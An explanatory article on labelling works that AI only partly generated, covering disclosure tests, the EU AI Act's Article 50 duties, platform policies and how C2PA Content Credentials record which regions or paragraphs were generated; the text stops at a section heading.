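# Disclosing Partial AI Involvement: How to Say Which Parts of a Work or an Answer Were Generated

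## What partial AI involvement is and why it is hard to label truthfully

Partial AI involvement means that AI generated or altered some elements of a work and people or cameras produced the rest. Examples include a song with a human singer over a synthetic backing track and a report whose author had a language model tidy the prose. Familiar labels such as "AI-generated" or "Made with AI" are hard to apply truthfully to these works because they describe a work as a whole.

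Suppose a newspaper runs a feature on the closure of a rural hospital. A reporter did the interviews and wrote all 2,000 words of the article, and a language model wrote the three-sentence summary at the top. The picture editor used a generative tool to remove a parked van from the lead photograph, and the tool filled the gap with plausible wall and tarmac. The audio version uses a clone of the reporter's voice. If the page has room for only one label, what could the newspaper truthfully put on it?

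Work made partly with AI is common, but statistics on AI use, like labels, tend not to distinguish it from fully generated work. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates, from a sample of more than five million web pages, that about 24% of crawlable pages held AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. That figure combines pages written from a prompt with pages that a model only revised. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025) separates the two to some extent. An AI detector flagged 9.1% of 186,000 newspaper articles from the summer of 2025 and classified 42.7% of the flagged articles as a mixture of human and AI writing, but the researchers could not tell what AI had done in the mixed articles. Of the 200 flagged articles they checked by hand, only seven disclosed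 any AI use to readers.

### The terms

An *item* is the whole thing someone publishes, such as the hospital feature, a film or a chatbot's answer. An *element* is a part of the item that can have its own origin, such as the summary, a voice line or a patch of a photograph. An element is *AI-generated* if AI made it from a prompt, *AI-modified* if AI altered material that already existed, and *AI-assisted* if a person made it and AI helped without supplying the substance. In the feature, the summary is AI-generated and the photograph is AI-modified. The audio is harder to classify because the sound is synthetic but the words are all the reporter's.

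Rulebooks draw these lines differently. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, a voluntary guide from June 2026 to the disclosure duties in the EU's AI Act, comes with an optional icon in three variants. PPC Land's *EU publishes free AI labelling icons ahead of August 2026 deadline* (2026) describes a basic icon for general disclosure, a "Fully AI-Generated" icon, and a "Partially AI-Modified" icon for existing human-made content that someone altered with AI. PayTechLaw's *EU AI Act new AI transparency icons explained* describes the "fully" icon as being for content with no human-created elements and no human editorial control apart from prompting. Neither specific icon suits the hospital feature. The "fully" icon is wrong because a reporter wrote the text, and the "partially" icon fits the photograph but not the summary, which a model wrote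 rather than modified. The newspaper could use the basic icon and add its own words, but it would still have to decide what those words should be.

The code also separates *marking* from *labelling*. Marking means putting a machine-readable signal in or on a file, which is the responsibility of the companies that build generative tools. Whoever publishes the result is responsible for labelling it with a notice that people can see or hear. Both depend on *provenance*, the record of where material came from and what people and tools did to it. One way to keep that record is *Content Credentials*, an open standard for attaching signed provenance records to media files, from an industry body, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA).

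An AI contribution is *material* if it changes what people would take the item to mean or show. In *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?*, Sekwenz (2026) observes that a single video may contain AI subtitles, synthetic voice correction, an edited background or fully generated people, and argues that the relevant question is whether AI "materially changes the communicative status of content". The next section covers where the law sets that threshold.

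### A label is an assertion

A label is a claim about an item, and it can be false. In C2PA, a Content Credential contains "assertions", which are statements about a file's origin, its modifications and the use of AI in it. A line of small print under a headline is the same kind of claim, with less detail.

For a wholly synthetic item the assertion is easy to get right. If someone typed a prompt and published the picture that came back, "AI-generated" is true of every part of it. (True, and sometimes useless. Every word of an AI assistant's answer is generated, and the user already knows that. What the user lacks is what each statement rests on: a document the assistant retrieved, an inference from other statements, a recollection from training, or nothing at all.)

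When AI made only some elements of an item, the label "AI-generated" can be read in two ways. It can mean that AI made every element, which is false of the hospital feature, or that AI made at least one, which is true but would be just as true if a model had written the whole article and a person had only taken the photograph. If a newspaper intends the second meaning, some readers will still take the first, overestimate AI's part and dismiss a month of reporting. "AI-assisted" understates AI's part, because it suggests a tool like a spell-checker and doesn't prepare readers for a cloned voice. "Contains AI-generated material" avoids both mistakes but doesn't specify which material, so a cautious reader may discount the interviews and trust the photograph. *More Human or More AI?* (Kusters, Prajod and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about journalism, that readers can overestimate or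 underestimate AI's role when a disclosure does not distinguish the contributions.

Finer grades help, but they can still hide which parts of a work AI generated. *The Reported Engagement with AI Level (REAL) Rating* (Goumiri, Cortez-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) proposes six levels, from 0 for no AI to 5 for media generated entirely from prompts. A creator grades the visual, audio and text sides of a work separately, then gives the whole work the highest of those grades. In the paper's example, a video game has human-written code, human-made 3D models and AI-generated background music. The code and models are Level 0 and the music is Level 4, so the game is Level 4. This rule sensibly prevents a large AI contribution from being hidden in an average. But a game with a human composer and a script that AI co-wrote would also be Level 4, so a player who cares about the writing and not the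 music can't tell from the rating whether AI helped write the script.

The newspaper can label the element itself by putting "AI wrote this summary" above the summary. That label is specific and true, but it can lead readers to draw conclusions about the other elements. If a homeowner asks which windows the storm broke and a neighbour answers "the kitchen one", the homeowner will assume the rest are intact, though the neighbour didn't say so. Linguists call this an exhaustive reading. Readers who see a label on the summary likewise tend to assume that the photograph is what the camera recorded and that the voice is a recording of a real person. This is *implied authenticity*, the audience's inference that anything without an AI label was made without AI.

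Some experimental evidence supports the worry, though it concerns separate items shown together rather than parts of one item. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), for instance, participants who saw labelled AI images alongside human-made ones more often believed misleading claims illustrated by the human-made images.

A speaker can cancel this kind of inference, as the neighbour could by adding "but I haven't looked round the back". A newspaper can do the same by saying what its label covers. If it labels the summary but doesn't mention the voice, the label makes the voice more misleading than it was before.

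### Why a percentage does not help

A percentage can be more exact than "partly" and still be irrelevant to what readers need to know. Kusters and colleagues list notations such as "75% AI, 25% Human" among the established ways of displaying proportions, and a publishing system can do the simple arithmetic by itself.

Take an article of 1,000 words. AI reworded 700 of them without changing a single claim. AI also wrote 12 more, and those 12 are a quotation that nobody said. The remaining 288 words are the reporter's own. Counting words gives

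(700 + 12) / 1,000 = 71.2% AI.

The part that matters is 12 / 1,000, or 1.2%.

The percentage is also a poor guide to whether the article has been corrected. If the editor deletes the false quotation, the article is honest, but AI's share is 700 of 988 words, or 70.9%. If the editor instead restores the reporter's original phrasing and leaves the quotation in, the share drops to 1.2%. A reader who preferred the lower percentage would choose the version with the fabricated quotation.

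There is also no common unit for measuring AI involvement. The audio version of the hospital feature is 0% AI if measured by words and 100% if measured by sound. The patch in the photograph might cover a twentieth of the frame, but that twentieth was the most newsworthy part of the picture if the van belonged to a firm carrying away the hospital's equipment. The REAL scale works better than a word count here because its upper levels depend partly on whether AI changed the meaning of the work. A grader who knew about the 12 words could give the article a high rating because of them, but readers would still not learn which 12 words to disbelieve.

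*Senior European journalist suspended for publishing AI-generated quotes* (Desmarais, 2026) describes an investigation by the Dutch newspaper NRC, which alleged that Peter Vandermeersch, a former chief executive of the publisher Mediahuis Ireland, had put dozens of fabricated quotations into 15 of 53 articles. Seven of the people he quoted confirmed that they had never made the statements. Vandermeersch wrote that he had used ChatGPT and similar tools to summarise long reports and had trusted the summaries. He said he should have presented the words as paraphrase. In *Did I Really Say That?* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2026), one of the people he misquoted rejected that defence, arguing that there was nothing to paraphrase because the words did not exist. The writer also describes losing time searching for the occasion on which they might have been spoken. Even an exact figure for the share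 of AI text in the articles would not have warned readers about those quotations.

### Contributions with no place in the result

Many AI contributions can't be located in the finished work, unlike the sentences, patches of pixels and voice tracks discussed so far. A reporter asks a model for an outline, follows it, and writes each sentence unaided. A novelist takes a plot twist from a chatbot. An editor lets a model choose among three drafts written by people. Nobody could highlight the AI part of the finished text in these cases, because AI wrote none of the text.

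Kusters and colleagues describe how AI's share shifts across the stages of newsroom work, from finding ideas through research and drafting to headlines and publication. The early stages leave the least trace. When a model condenses a 400-page inquiry for a reporter, it affects the feature mostly through the material the reporter never reads, which can't be labelled because it doesn't appear in the feature.

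Existing schemes recognise such contributions by describing what the AI did rather than where its output appears in the work. Level 2 of the REAL scale, called "Brainstorming", covers AI that supplied ideas, structure or summaries for a work that a person then wrote, and Goumiri and colleagues rate their own paper at that level. The U.S. Copyright Office made a related distinction in its 2025 report on whether AI-assisted works can have copyright. A songwriter who has AI brainstorm or outline, "referencing, but not incorporating, the output", should keep copyright in the song, according to the passage quoted in Privacy World's *Copyrighting AI generated works requires sufficient human control over the expressive elements* (2025).

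AI contributions that can't be located in a specific part of a work can still affect what a reader believes. Most outlines don't, but suppose the hospital reporter had 40 letters of complaint and a model picked the four to quote. Each quotation is genuine and humans wrote every word of the article, but the reader's picture of what patients complained about still depends on the model's choice. Because the article contains no generated passage to label, a disclosure has to describe what the model did ("a language model selected the letters").

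### Where a part came from and whether it is true

All these labels describe a text's origin, but people read them as if they described its accuracy. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) and earlier experiments found that an AI label makes a text seem less accurate even when the wording is identical. The two properties are separate. The summary above the hospital feature may be generated and correct in every detail, while the reporter, working without AI, may have got the number of beds wrong.

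AI generation and factual error are statistically linked. Russell and colleagues checked 100 newspaper articles that their detector classed as AI-generated and 100 that it classed as human-written. They found at least one hallucinated claim, meaning a fluent but false or unsupported one, in 41% of the first group and 5% of the second. Knowing that an article came from a model was therefore a good reason to check it but not to reject it, since 59 of the 100 had no such claim. Honest labels would also have given no warning about the five articles in the second group that contained one.

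The label "AI-generated quote" can fit both genuine and false quotations. Russell and colleagues examined a Calexico Chronicle article that the detector classified as human-written, except for a quotation about planting trees at schools that looked AI-generated. The researchers think the person quoted probably supplied it. If so, the quotation is genuine, because the speaker adopted the model's words, as officials adopt the words of press officers. A model also composed Vandermeersch's quotations, but those were false.

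Better record-keeping will not close this gap. C2PA states that Content Credentials make no judgement about whether provenance data is "true". A valid credential shows that the record is well formed, that nobody has tampered with it, and that a trusted party signed it. For example, a photographer can stage a scene and still sign a valid record of the exposure.

### The objection from co-creation

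Some critics think the search for a better partial label is misconceived. Germani and Spitale (2026) give the fullest version of this argument in *Beyond "AI-Generated" Labels*. They hold that authorship requires intention and a willingness to answer for the result. Generative models have neither, so they are instruments, and the person who directs them remains the author, much as nobody calls a landscape photograph "camera-generated". That person prompts the model, selects, rewrites or discards its output, and prompts it again. Calling a single document AI-generated or human-generated therefore "presupposes clean authorship boundaries that the creative process itself does not respect". The argument does not cover fully automated output, such as bot posts, because it involves no creative process that a label could misdescribe.

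A newsroom might transcribe its interviews with speech-to-text software, condense background documents with a summariser and ask a generator for alternative headlines, before editors choose, rewrite and check. Which of these layers would carry the label? The Italian writer Andrea Colamedici published the book *Hypnocracy* under the name of an invented author, Jianwei Xun. He later explained that he had curated and edited passages from ChatGPT and Claude and interwoven them with his own, and that nobody could now clearly say who wrote what. A watermark, the hidden signal that some models embed in their output, would not show this either. Watermarks tend to work all or nothing, so a lightly edited AI draft may still trigger detection, while a heavily rewritten one may pass as human.

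This argument succeeds against whole-item labels, but it doesn't rule out disclosing parts of a mixed work separately. It is about who authored the work, and a reader of the hospital feature mostly has other questions, such as whether the nurse said that sentence or whether there was a van. Those questions have answers under any theory of authorship, and a particular part of the feature can mislead readers about them. Germani and Spitale come close to granting this. They accept that people want to know whether a quotation is real and whether anyone verified a claim, and they recommend a short notice of what was generated, how it was verified and by whom. To say what was generated, the writer of the notice has to divide the work into parts.

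The newsroom question can also be answered layer by layer. An error in the transcript may lead to a misquotation, so it matters whether someone checked the quotations against the recording. The summariser matters if its claims reached the article unchecked. The headline may need no disclosure, because an editor chose it, rewrote it and takes responsibility for it.

Copyright law offers a precedent for dividing works this way, though for a different purpose. The U.S. Copyright Office holds that if someone puts their own work into an AI system and that work remains perceptible in the output, they are the author of "at least that portion" of the output. In *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report*, the Office distinguished human creativity expressed through AI, which keeps its protection, from material "whose expressive elements are determined by a machine", which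 should get none. The Office draws this line even though it may be hard to find in a given paragraph.

The critics are right that some human and AI contributions can't be separated. Labeling *Hypnocracy* sentence by sentence would claim a precision that its own author disclaims, so the truthful disclosure is an account of how he worked. But the name on the cover was quite clearly separable from the rest of the book. It belonged to an author who did not exist, and readers could be wrong about that without having any view on who wrote which paragraph.

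## Deciding whether an AI contribution must be disclosed

If the newspaper disclosed every use of AI in the hospital feature, it would have to list more than the summary, the photograph and the cloned voice. A spell-checker went over the article, speech-to-text software transcribed the interviews, and the photographer's camera probably used machine learning to focus, though few readers want to hear about that. Most disclosure rules use one or more of three tests: whether anyone used AI at all, whether AI changed the meaning, and whether the audience would feel misled if it found out.

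### Three tests

The any-use test requires people to disclose any use of AI, however small. The best argument for it is that the other tests let publishers judge their own use of AI. A publisher allowed to leave out immaterial uses will tend to decide that its own were immaterial, and outsiders can't easily check, because they never hear about the undisclosed edits. The any-use test also avoids guessing at what readers care about. Some only want to know whether the quotations are real, while others would rather not pay for AI work, however accurate. A few platforms have adopted the test. Gao, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Governance of AI-Generated Content*, collected the published policies of 40 popular social media platforms between April and June 2025. Two of them, OnlyFans and Pixabay, required users to disclose all AI-generated content without exception.

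If every use of AI must be disclosed, the label will soon appear on almost everything. Readers will learn to ignore it if a spell-checked article carries the same label as an article with an invented quotation.

Under the materiality test, an AI contribution must be disclosed if it changed what the item means or shows. This test comes closest to what readers rely on. In the 1,000-word article from the previous section, it requires disclosure of the 12 words that make up a false quotation, but not the 700 reworded words. An editor can often apply it by comparing the versions before and after the edit, but not when AI made an element from nothing, because there is no earlier version. The test is also hard to apply to the cloned voice, which changes none of the reporter's words.

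Sekwenz's phrase for what AI has to change, "communicative status", suggests a broader version of the test that can cover the cloned voice. One natural reading is that an item's status is the kind of evidence people take it to be. A recording of the reporter is evidence that the reporter spoke, and a clone isn't, even if it says the same words. Sekwenz gives beauty filters, AI-generated captions, background extension and face-swapping as borderline cases, and argues that they need finer categories than "real" and "fake".

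Sekwenz also argues that provenance systems, platform interfaces and reporting practices, along with legal definitions, determine when content is "AI-generated enough" to need a label. If an upload form offers only a yes-or-no switch, a creator who used a beauty filter must choose one or the other, even if the law makes finer distinctions. A platform may demote or remove genuine work that is falsely labelled as AI-generated, so Sekwenz wants people to be able to find out which elements a platform classified as AI-made and to challenge the decision.

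Under the audience test, an AI contribution must be disclosed if people would feel misled on finding out later. The best argument for the test is that disclosure exists to protect trust, so a rule may as well be based on trust directly. The test clearly covers the cloned voice, because listeners who thought they were hearing the reporter would be annoyed to learn otherwise. It also allows for genre, since nobody feels cheated by a generated dragon in a fantasy film. But a publisher has to predict the reactions of people who disagree with one another and whose expectations change. If enough newspapers clone their reporters' voices, listeners will stop expecting a human reader, and the duty to disclose will fade because the practice has spread.

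The tests give different results for the hospital feature. The any-use test requires disclosure of everything, including the autofocus. The materiality test, read narrowly, requires disclosure of the photograph if the van was newsworthy, but not of the voice. The audience test requires disclosure of the voice, but might not require it for an accurate summary that an editor had checked.

### What Article 50 requires

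The EU's AI Act uses all three tests in different places. Article 50 sets out its transparency duties, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (July 2026) explain them with examples.

Article 50 divides the relevant duties between providers, who develop AI systems and put them on the market, and deployers, who use them professionally. For the hospital feature, the company behind the image tool is a provider and the newspaper is a deployer. The reporter and the picture editor aren't deployers, because they work under the newspaper's instructions. A platform that only hosts the article isn't a deployer either. A newspaper outside the EU is also a deployer under the Act if it foresees that people in the EU will see the output. Individuals who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes are exempt from the deployer's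 duties. According to *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), that exemption could cover a large share of the social media users who make and spread AI content.

Under Article 50(2), the provider of a system that generates or manipulates images, audio, video or text must make sure that the output carries a machine-readable mark and that people have a means of detecting it. This duty starts out close to the any-use test, because the Commission states that material combining AI and human work also counts as synthetic. A photograph can therefore need a mark even if a tool generated only the patch where the van stood. However, the provider doesn't have to keep a full record of what happened to the file, so a lawful mark may show that AI altered the photograph without showing which part.

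Two exceptions then bring in materiality. The provider needs no mark for "standard editing", which the Commission describes as preparing existing content for publication without generating new content. Nor does it need one if the system does not substantially alter the input or its meaning. Editing stops being standard when it changes content in a material way that affects its "meaning, style or intent". (Article 50 also has an exception for systems that the law authorises for fighting crime.)

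The marking duty does not cover some kinds of output, including source code, very short text such as single words and image captions, and the output of systems that only select or rank existing material. If a model had picked the four letters of complaint for the reporter to quote, the provider would not have had to mark that selection.

The deployer's duties to label content are in Article 50(4). The newspaper can't rely on the provider's hidden mark, because people must be able to notice the label without special tools. One of these duties covers deepfakes. Under the Act, a deepfake is an image, video or sound recording that AI made or altered. It must resemble something "existing", such as a person, place or event, and it must be one that "would falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful". The European Commission interprets "existing" broadly. An invented person counts if such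 a person could plausibly exist, but a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower does not.

The requirement of a false appearance is a legal version of the audience test. It depends on what the foreseeable audience expects in that setting, regardless of whether the deployer meant to deceive anyone. The Commission also rejects the average viewer as the standard. If the audience is likely to include children, or adults who know little about AI, a false impression among them may be enough.

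Editing out a passer-by or correcting the colours will usually change an image too little to create a deepfake. The Commission is more cautious about journalistic images, where substantial AI editing of background details, beyond normal editorial practice, may affect whether people see the picture as authentic. The missing van could be such a case. The cloned voice is close to one of the Commission's examples of a deepfake, in which the voices of a newspaper podcast's presenters and a guest are cloned to discuss the news.

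If a deepfake is part of an evidently artistic, satirical or fictional work, the deployer can disclose it in a way that doesn't spoil the work. If the deepfake is both creative and informative, the ordinary rule applies.

Article 50(4) also covers text, but only text published to inform the public on matters of public interest. The Commission says these matters include public health, consumer safety and any economic or cultural development that people might debate. The duty doesn't cover an AI-generated fantasy novel or a news summary that a chatbot shows only to the user who asked for it. It covers the hospital summary, which closely resembles the Commission's example of an AI-generated summary of a human-written newspaper article about a town council's decision.

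### The exception for edited text

The newspaper might still not have to label the summary. The duty does not apply if a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing the text and the text has been through human review or editorial control.

According to the European Commission, human review means that someone with relevant knowledge examines the substance, and editorial control means that an editor has real authority to change or reject it. Both include checking the facts. A spell-check, an automated review or an editor's cursory approval is not enough. The exception no longer applies if anyone uses AI to make substantive changes after the editor has approved the text. The publisher should also make it easy to find out who holds editorial responsibility and how to contact them.

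There is a good case for this exception. Readers of a news summary mainly need it to be accurate, and an editor who has checked the facts and can be held to account gives them more assurance than a label would. The exception also gives publishers a reason to check the facts, and it fits Germani and Spitale's view that the author is the person who answers for the result.

But readers can't tell whether a newspaper verified its AI summary or only glanced at it, because the page is unlabelled either way. Fabricated quotations like Vandermeersch's should not qualify for the exception, since a proper fact-check would have exposed them. Yet readers wouldn't know that the checking had failed until someone investigated.

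The exception also doesn't depend on how much AI wrote. An article generated entirely by AI needs no label if an editor reviewed it properly, but a human-written article on the same subject may need one if AI altered a few paragraphs and nobody checked them.

Images and audio have no equivalent exception. The newspaper could lawfully label the cloned voice and leave its reviewed summary unlabelled on the same page, but this would still create implied authenticity for the text.

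### Dates and legal force

Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. Providers whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December to comply with the marking duty (European Commission, *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers*, 2026), and that transition period has now ended (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026). Deployers had no transition period for labelling. In August, Anthropic was reported to have set out how it would mark text from its assistant Claude (Uuk, *The Watermarking Era*, 2026).

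Nobody has to label deepfakes they made, or public-interest text they published, before August. But if AI wrote an article in July and a newspaper published it in September, the article needs a label unless the editorial exception applies. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower figure applies.

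The formal status of the guidelines is less clear. On 20 July the Commission approved only the content of a draft. According to the European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), formal adoption would follow when all the language versions were available, and the guidelines would apply only from then. The Commission's web page *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), last updated on 5 November, describes the guidelines as adopted but gives no date of formal adoption. It offers them in 23 of the EU's 24 official languages, all but Romanian.

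This makes little practical difference, because the guidelines are non-binding in any case, only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively, and the duties don't depend on the guidelines.

### Six edits under the guidelines

The Commission gives long lists of edits that do and don't need a mark. The table below shows six of them. Its last column covers the publisher's separate duty to add a visible label, which follows different criteria.

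| Edit | Must the provider mark the output? | Must the publisher label it? |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting spelling | No | No |
| Translating a text | No | Possibly, if it is public-interest text that nobody reviewed |
| Colouring a black-and-white photograph | No | Only if the result counts as a deepfake |
| Summarising a text | Yes | Yes for public-interest text, unless the editorial exception applies |
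| Removing a person so that the meaning changes | Yes | Yes, if the result falsely appears authentic |
| Synthesising a real person's voice | Yes | Yes, if listeners would take it for the real person |

An unreviewed AI translation of the hospital feature may need a visible label from the newspaper, although the company that supplied the translation tool doesn't have to mark it. The European Commission exempts AI translations from marking, but its examples of text that needs no label because a human reviewed it include a translation of a human-written article. That example would be unnecessary if translations never needed a label.

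### Where the line looks arbitrary

A summary needs a mark and a translation doesn't, even though a three-sentence summary can be faithful to the original. A translation replaces every word, and dropping a single "not" can reverse a sentence. One defence of the distinction is that a translator tries to keep everything, while anyone writing a summary has to leave most things out and so makes an editorial judgement about what to keep. That is a sensible reason for treating them differently, but it doesn't show whether a particular summary or translation preserved the meaning.

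Colouring a black-and-white photograph raises a similar problem, because a model has to guess many of the colours. The European Commission exempts this conversion but requires a mark for altering a person's skin colour. Colouring a portrait involves choosing a skin colour, so if the model gets it badly wrong, the same edit seems both exempt and subject to marking.

The treatment of voices is also inconsistent. The Commission exempts assistive technology that lets people with disabilities communicate, including customised synthetic voices, because it doesn't alter the meaning of what they say. The same reasoning would exempt the reporter's cloned voice, which reads out the reporter's exact words, yet that voice must be marked.

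The Commission's wording leaves it unclear whether AI rewriting that changes only style needs a mark. In its general description, editing goes beyond the standard kind if it materially affects "meaning, style or intent". In its examples, rewriting needs a mark if it changes "style, structure and meaning". Suppose AI turns a stiff paragraph into a chatty one without changing its claims. The paragraph needs a mark under the wording with "or" but arguably doesn't under the wording with "and". The 700 reworded words in the earlier example could likewise need a mark or not, depending on which wording applies.

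These inconsistencies are easier to understand given who has to apply the rule. The marking duty falls on the provider, which doesn't know what the edited result is for. The same software operation can remove a passer-by from a holiday photograph or a minister from a photograph of a meeting, but only removing the minister is likely to change what the picture shows in a way that matters to anyone else. A list of exempt tasks has practical advantages because software can detect a request for translation much more easily than a change of meaning.

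A cautious provider could mark every removal. That would be safe for the provider, but it would bring back the any-use test for that kind of edit, and a mark on the holiday photograph would tell people very little. The publisher can better judge whether an edit is material because it knows the subject and the audience, but it also has more reason to decide that an edit doesn't matter when disclosing it would be awkward.

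### How other rules draw the line

Other bodies set their thresholds for different purposes. The U.S. Copyright Office, in its March 2023 registration guidance, tells applicants to disclose AI-generated material in a work and to exclude it from their claim if it is more than *de minimis*, or trivial. The Office wants to know which parts of the work the applicant can own, which doesn't depend on whether the AI material is accurate or would mislead anyone.

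Amazon's *Content Guidelines* for Kindle Direct Publishing base disclosure on whether the author or the AI created the content. Authors must tell Amazon about AI-generated text, images and translations, "even if you applied substantial edits afterwards". They don't have to disclose AI-assisted work, in which they wrote the text themselves and used AI to edit it, check it for errors or suggest ideas. If one author rewrote a model's draft and another had a model refine their own, they could finish with identical chapters, but only the first would have to disclose the AI's involvement. The guidelines don't require authors to tell their readers.

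YouTube's *Disclosing use of GenAI content* comes closest to the audience test. Creators must disclose realistic content that AI generated or meaningfully altered. They don't have to disclose minor edits, which YouTube defines as mainly aesthetic changes that couldn't mislead viewers about what happened. Beauty filters, captions and help with a script are exempt. YouTube treats AI-generated music more strictly, requiring creators to disclose it whenever it is the main focus of a video.

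YouTube has also narrowed its disclosure rule to cover fewer tools. The version in place in April 2026, *Disclosing use of altered or synthetic content*, applied to content made with any editing tool, but the current one covers only content made with AI. A convincing fake made by hand in ordinary editing software therefore no longer seems to require disclosure, though it could mislead viewers just as badly.

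China has the strictest rule of this group. According to Gao and colleagues, its *Measures for Labeling AI-Generated Content* requires labels on AI-generated content in any medium and any public online space. At the time of their study, no other country had such rules nationwide.

Their survey of 40 platforms found much less agreement. Only nine defined AI-generated content or related terms, and 14 had rules or recommendations about users disclosing it. Six of those 14, including Facebook, TikTok and YouTube, focused on realistic content that might mislead people. Three platforms for art and writing, DeviantArt, Medium and Pixiv, focused more on authorship and required disclosure when AI had a significant part in the work. DeviantArt did not require it for a small, insignificant AI component in an image that was mainly the user's own. Pixiv counted a work as AI-generated only if AI had done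 all or most of the production. That rule has the same weakness as a percentage. Behance and Flickr only encouraged disclosure.

To see how far the rules diverge, suppose the hospital reporter expands the feature into a short book. A model translates the book into Spanish, and the reporter heavily corrects the translation. The reporter also makes a video in which a clone of their own voice reads from the original, with the Spanish text as captions. The table shows whether each rule calls for a mark or disclosure.

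| Rule | AI translation with human corrections | The reporter's own cloned voice |
|---|---|---|
| EU marking duty | No | Yes |
| U.S. Copyright Office | Yes, for the AI material that remains, if more than trivial | Probably, in a claim to the sound recording |
| Amazon KDP | Yes | No; the rule covers text, images and translations |
| YouTube | No, if used for captions | No |
| China, as Gao and colleagues describe it | Yes | Yes |

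The EU rule doesn't require a mark on the translation, but the reporter must declare it to Amazon, however much they corrected it. The voice needs a mark in the EU, while YouTube exempts creators who clone their own voices for voiceovers or dubs. YouTube would require disclosure if the reporter cloned a nurse's voice to say a sentence the nurse never spoke, because creators must disclose content that makes a real person appear to say something they didn't say.

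Amazon's rule depends on whether a person or a model made the first Spanish version. YouTube's depends on whose voice the software cloned and, if it was someone else's, whether that person ever said the words. The reporter can't work out these facts from the finished book and video alone, so someone has to write them down while the work is being made.

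## Recording which parts were generated with Content Credentials

Content Credentials let software record these facts while people work. If the picture editor removes the van from the hospital photograph with a program that supports the standard, the program can record which tool did it, when, and which patch of wall the tool filled in. C2PA's white paper *Use of Content Credentials to identity synthetic and non-synthetic content* (July 2026) explains how developers can do this for generative AI. The white paper is only guidance, and C2PA's technical specification takes precedence.

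### How a record is built

C2PA's specification, *Content Credentials* (2026), describes how a program builds a record out of assertions. One assertion might name the camera that took a photograph, and another might list the edits. The program gathers references to the assertions into a *claim* and signs it on behalf of a company or person, producing the *claim signature*. The assertions, claim and signature make up a *manifest*. A file can carry several manifests, usually one for each major stage of its history, and together they are its Content Credentials.

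Content Credentials use hashes to detect tampering. A hash is a short string that a program computes from data, and changing a single byte of the data produces a different string. The claim includes hashes of the assertions, and one assertion holds a hash of the picture. If somebody changes the picture or an assertion, the hashes no longer match, and a checking program reports the mismatch.

Suppose the hospital photographer's camera supports the standard. It writes the first manifest when the photographer takes the picture. The editing program adds a second when the picture editor exports the version without the van. Each manifest begins its list of actions with either "created", for a new file, or "opened", for a file that already existed. Version 2.2 of the specification, C2PA's *Content Credentials*, requires a "created" action to include a source type, which describes how the content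 was made. An "opened" action doesn't need one, but it must point to the original file.

That earlier file is an *ingredient* of the new one. C2PA's implementation guidance distinguishes three kinds of ingredient. The original photograph is the "parent" of the edited version. The clips and voice tracks in a video are its "components". A prompt or sample picture given to a generative model is an "input".

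Sometimes the list of ingredients is enough to show which part AI made. In *Content provenance and authentication for trusted content with C2PA*, Hoffmann, Arcidiacono and colleagues at the European Broadcasting Union (2025) describe a video editor who uses AI to stretch an audio clip by several seconds. The finished video's record lists the stretched audio as an ingredient, and the audio's own record shows the AI edit. Someone checking the video can therefore trace the AI work to that clip.

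### What the source types mean

The source types come from a vocabulary maintained by the International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), a standards body for the news industry. C2PA's white paper lists four for work that involves generative AI. The examples in the last column apply them to the hospital feature.

| Source type | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully generated (`trainedAlgorithmicMedia`) | A model made all of it, without directly using existing media as its main input | An illustration made from a prompt |
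| Composite with generated media (`compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia`) | Someone used a generative model to add to, correct or enhance existing material | The photograph without the van |
| Synthetic composite (`compositeSynthetic`) | The item combines several elements, and AI generated at least one | A video with filmed interviews and a cloned voice |
| Human edits (`humanEdits`) | A person made the content or the change | A designer's retouching of the illustration |

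The second and third are easy to confuse. IPTC added the second because "synthetic composite" was not specific enough for inpainting, where a model fills in part of a picture, or outpainting, where it extends a picture beyond its edges. IPTC's announcement shows an outpainted version of Vermeer's *Girl with a Pearl Earring*.

Removing a tree and replacing a face have the same source type, so the source type doesn't show how much an edit matters. What counts as "fully generated" is also a little uncertain. Hoffmann and colleagues gave Adobe's image generator Firefly a photograph of Geneva on a sunny day and asked for lava, an erupting volcano and a plane crash. Firefly recorded the result as fully generated and listed the photograph as an input, without a thumbnail. That is defensible, because the photograph only guided the structure of the new picture. But anyone who saw only the source type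 wouldn't know that the picture was based on a real view of Geneva.

"Human edits" can mislead in the opposite direction. When the designer retouches the generated illustration, the newest manifest contains "opened" followed by a human edit, while the AI origin is in the older manifest. A program that reads only the newest manifest would present the illustration as human work.

### Locating the part

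An action can include a "changes" field, which lists the regions that the action affected. In an image, a region is a rectangle, circle or polygon, measured in pixels or percentages. In one example from C2PA's white paper, a five-cornered polygon surrounds a generated vehicle in the foreground of a picture.

In audio and video, a region can be a span of time. The white paper gives the example of a song in which AI replaced a vocal phrase between 68 and 72 seconds. In another example, AI replaced a speaker's face in a video between 32.5 and 47 seconds, and the region combines that time span with a rectangle. A region can also be a single track, so the newspaper could mark the cloned voice in a video without marking the images. However, C2PA's specification does not define how viewing software should use a combination of ranges, so two programs could display the replaced face differently.

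A tagged PDF contains a hidden outline of its sections and paragraphs, so a record can identify exactly which paragraphs were generated. The white paper uses such an outline to mark paragraphs 3 to 5 of the first section as an AI-generated executive summary. In an untagged PDF, the record can only give a page and a rectangle on that page.

Developers have to be careful with the numbering. The first section is "Sect[1]" in the white paper, but an example in version 2.3 of the specification uses "Sect[0]", which suggests counting from zero. For the white paper's example, a viewer that counted from zero would highlight the fourth to sixth paragraphs of the second section, which a person may have written, and leave the AI summary unmarked.

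### The photograph with a tree missing

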